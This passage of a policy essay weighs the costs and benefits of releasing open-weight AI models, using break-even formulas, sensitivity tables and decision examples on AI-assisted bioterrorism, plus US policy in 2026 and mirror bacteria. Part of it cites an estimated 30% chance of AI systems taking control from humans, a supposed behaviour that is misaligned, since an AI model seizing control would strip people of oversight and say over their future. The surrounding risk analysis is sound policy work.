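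Greenblatt puts Covid-19's death toll at about 30 million and thinks the release would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But an added chance of 0.1% gives only 30,000 expected deaths a year. To get 100,000, the added chance has to be about 0.33%, or some of the pandemics have to be much worse than Covid-19. He does expect much of the harm to come from extreme cases, including a wave of imitators after a first attack that gets a lot of attention.

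Greenblatt uses a lower probability than Righetti and a much higher death toll. Righetti's AI scenario adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average. Greenblatt's added chance is 0.33%, about a third of that, but his pandemic kills twelve times as many people. When Righetti's medians are converted to averages, the two estimates differ only by a factor of about two, which is small given how uncertain both are.

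Greenblatt values the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open release would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% more than a closed release of the same model would, and he doubts that it does. Even so, he thinks open release is probably beneficial overall. He puts the chance that AI systems take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expects open-weight models to reduce that chance by helping outside researchers and making the public more aware of AI.

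That conclusion requires only a tiny reduction in the chance of human extinction. A hundred thousand people are about one in 82,000 of the world's population, so if we count only lives, each year of such deaths is worth accepting if it lowers that chance by more than one in 82,000. Someone who considers an AI takeover practically impossible could accept the figure of 100,000 deaths and reach the opposite conclusion. Greenblatt himself doesn't campaign for release, because many people would die and the benefit is uncertain.

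A reader objected that safety researchers mostly use small open-weight models and hardly use the largest ones. If so, companies could release the small models and keep the large ones closed without losing much of the benefit. Greenblatt replied that researchers would increasingly use somewhat bigger models, but he agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain.

### The break-even point

Let *r* be the number of catastrophes a year that universal access adds to the baseline, *D* the average number of deaths in each, and *V* the money value of preventing one death. A restriction may not prevent all of this harm, so let *f* be the share it does prevent, and let *B* be the yearly benefit that people lose because of it. The restriction breaks even when

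*f* × *r* × *D* × *V* = *B*

and dividing gives the break-even rate:

*r* = *B* / (*f* × *D* × *V*)

*B* is hard to estimate. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, claims that open-weight models lower the cost of AI across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing because any company with servers can offer the same model.

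Suppose the lost benefit is $50 billion a year, an invented figure. Righetti uses an American government value of about $8.75 million per life, so $50 billion is equivalent to about 5,700 lives. If each epidemic kills 2.5 million people and the restriction prevents all the added harm, the break-even rate is 0.23% a year, or one epidemic every 440 years.

A restriction in one country may prevent much less. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. An attacker could download one of those instead. If an American restriction prevented only a tenth of the harm, the break-even rate would be ten times as high.

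### Which input decides the verdict

The four-factor formula shows which doubts matter. For the science graduates alone in Righetti's AI scenario, *N* is 20 million and *i* is 0.06 per million. The chance *s* that an attempt works is 2.2%, which is an 11% chance of success in the laboratory multiplied by a 20% chance of success in the spread. The share 1 − *d* that gets past the obstacles is 26%. With 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, these inputs give about 17,000 deaths a year, three times the break-even figure. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, using ranges based on Righetti's.

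| Input | Range | Deaths a year | Crosses the break-even of 5,700? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access, *N* | 10–40 million | 8,600–34,000 | no |
| Attempts per million people a year, *i* | 0.006–0.6 | 1,700–172,000 | yes |
| Chance that an attempt works, *s* | 1.1–4.4% | 8,600–34,000 | no |
| Share that gets past the obstacles, 1 − *d* | 10–70% | 6,600–46,000 | no |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000–10 million | 700–69,000 | yes |

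(The graduates would cause about 800 of these deaths a year even without AI's help, too few to change any answer in the table.)

Of the four factors, only the attempt rate changes the verdict. Restriction and release are equally good at 0.02 attempts per million graduates each year, or one in 50 million. The airline pilots' rate is about 40 times higher, which favours restriction, and the rate for groups like Aum Shinrikyo is about 5,000 times lower, which favours release. The choice here therefore depends on which record is the better guide to the graduates' attempt rate.

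The range for *s* assumes that AI has the effect Righetti describes. If laboratory success stayed at 1%, there would be about 1,600 deaths a year and restriction would do more harm than good. A trial that finds little uplift can therefore settle the decision in favour of release. If the trial finds a large uplift, the decision still depends on the attempt rate and the death toll.

Varying one input at a time also misses the effect of changing several together. In Righetti's tests, raising the graduates' laboratory success to 10% left the total under 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their attempt rate to one per million left it under 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000 deaths a year.

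### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

A company can withdraw a closed model but loses control of an open-weight one on release, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. This difference alone can determine the decision.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being dangerous. People will use it for five years, and it will bring $50 billion in benefits each year. If it is dangerous, it will also do $200 billion of harm each year. A one-year test will show whether it is dangerous. The table gives the totals in billions of dollars.

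| Policy | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to recall it | +250 | −750 | +50 |
| Wait for the test, release only if safe | +200 | 0 | +160 |
| Release now, recall it if the test shows danger | +250 | −150 | +170 |

Releasing the weights today would do more good than harm on average, but waiting would be much better. If the company could recall the model, releasing it today would be best. So it makes sense to offer the model now but withhold its weights for a year.

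Waiting is only worthwhile if it produces evidence. If nobody ran the test, releasing after a year's delay would be worth $40 billion on average, less than releasing at once. A developer can also get some evidence before release, as OpenAI did with its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models.

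The essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recommends a different kind of waiting, in which campaigners demand early action only where the first disaster would come too late. Its reason is that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after the first small one. The essay puts AI takeover in the category that needs early action, but not hacking, because governments would step in after billions of dollars of damage. It predicts that bioterrorism would also give a warning, because AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly.

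The essay concedes that there might be no attack between those two points. If attempts happened once every two years on average, and AI took a year to get from one point to the other, the chance of no attempt in that year would be 61%. The essay also doesn't address the fact that a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave every model already published on people's computers. Waiting for a small disaster therefore works best for technologies that governments can take back.

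Governments and companies also have options between a ban and unrestricted release. Greenblatt guesses that removing virology from a model's training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and that strict screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. In the graduates' example, cutting the risk by a factor of three would bring the deaths down almost exactly to the break-even point. The Manhattan Institute proposes that companies publish capable models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation, in return for legal permission to cooperate on security.

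### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is insufficient, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. In July 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report President Biden had ordered. The report found that the evidence justified neither restricting open weights at that time nor ruling out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for specified signs of danger and be ready to act. In practice this left the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions.

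The Trump administration has gone further in the same direction. Its July 2025 action plan encouraged open-weight models. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. The programme excludes Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, and American ones, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which adds that the American models could be included later if their capabilities jump. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. On 24 November 2026 a White House official described the policy as "strong support", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

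These are policy decisions and don't show that open weights are safe. Companies on both sides of the argument have money at stake. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells more chips when more firms run their own models, warned against "premature restrictions". Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells access to closed models, replied that sufficiently capable open models could help people spread disease.

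Narayanan and Kapoor think whoever wants a restriction should have to justify it, and that the justification should be especially clear when the restriction would burden some people much more than others. Righetti's model only partly meets this standard, because anyone can open the online version and change the numbers, but the attempt rate is still largely his judgement. The harms of release are uneven too, since a pandemic would kill people who never used the released model and had no say in its release.

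In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, Narayanan and colleagues argue that governments should base AI policy on evidence and use policy to produce more of it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about safety, protect outside researchers and monitor harms after release. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

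The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, because Casper and his colleagues also want governments to begin with rules that bring evidence to light. What remains in dispute is what to do before the evidence arrives. A standard of proof amounts to a judgement about which mistake is worse. In the earlier example, holding back a safe model for good loses $250 billion, and releasing a dangerous one loses $750 billion, so restriction is better whenever the chance of danger is above

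250 / (250 + 750) = 25%

Someone who demands 95% certainty of danger before restricting a technology is treating a mistaken restriction as 19 times as bad as a mistaken release, and someone who demands 95% certainty of safety before releasing it is assuming the reverse. Either could be right about a particular technology, but they should defend the ratio, which is unlikely to be the same for a chatbot and a pathogen.

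### Mirror bacteria

Sometimes nobody can safely collect the decisive evidence, as with mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues, a group of 38 scientists, warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems and natural predators might largely fail to stop such a bacterium, which could then spread and kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale.

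The most direct test would be to make a mirror bacterium and see whether it spreads, but that experiment could itself cause the disaster. Researchers can instead study separate mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce, and reason from the results. Adamala and colleagues therefore said that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

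The break-even formula supports them, because the benefits lost are small and the possible harm is enormous. If giving up mirror bacteria cost $1 billion a year and a disaster would kill a billion people, restriction would break even if the yearly chance of disaster were about one in nine million. As with the dropped pencil, this calculation is a weak argument without a known mechanism, so the group published a technical report of about 300 pages that other scientists can examine.

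The timing also helped. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so there was no product to withdraw and no industry to compensate. Some of them had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss limits, and disagreed about how much of the preparatory work should stop, because some of it could also lead to new medicines.
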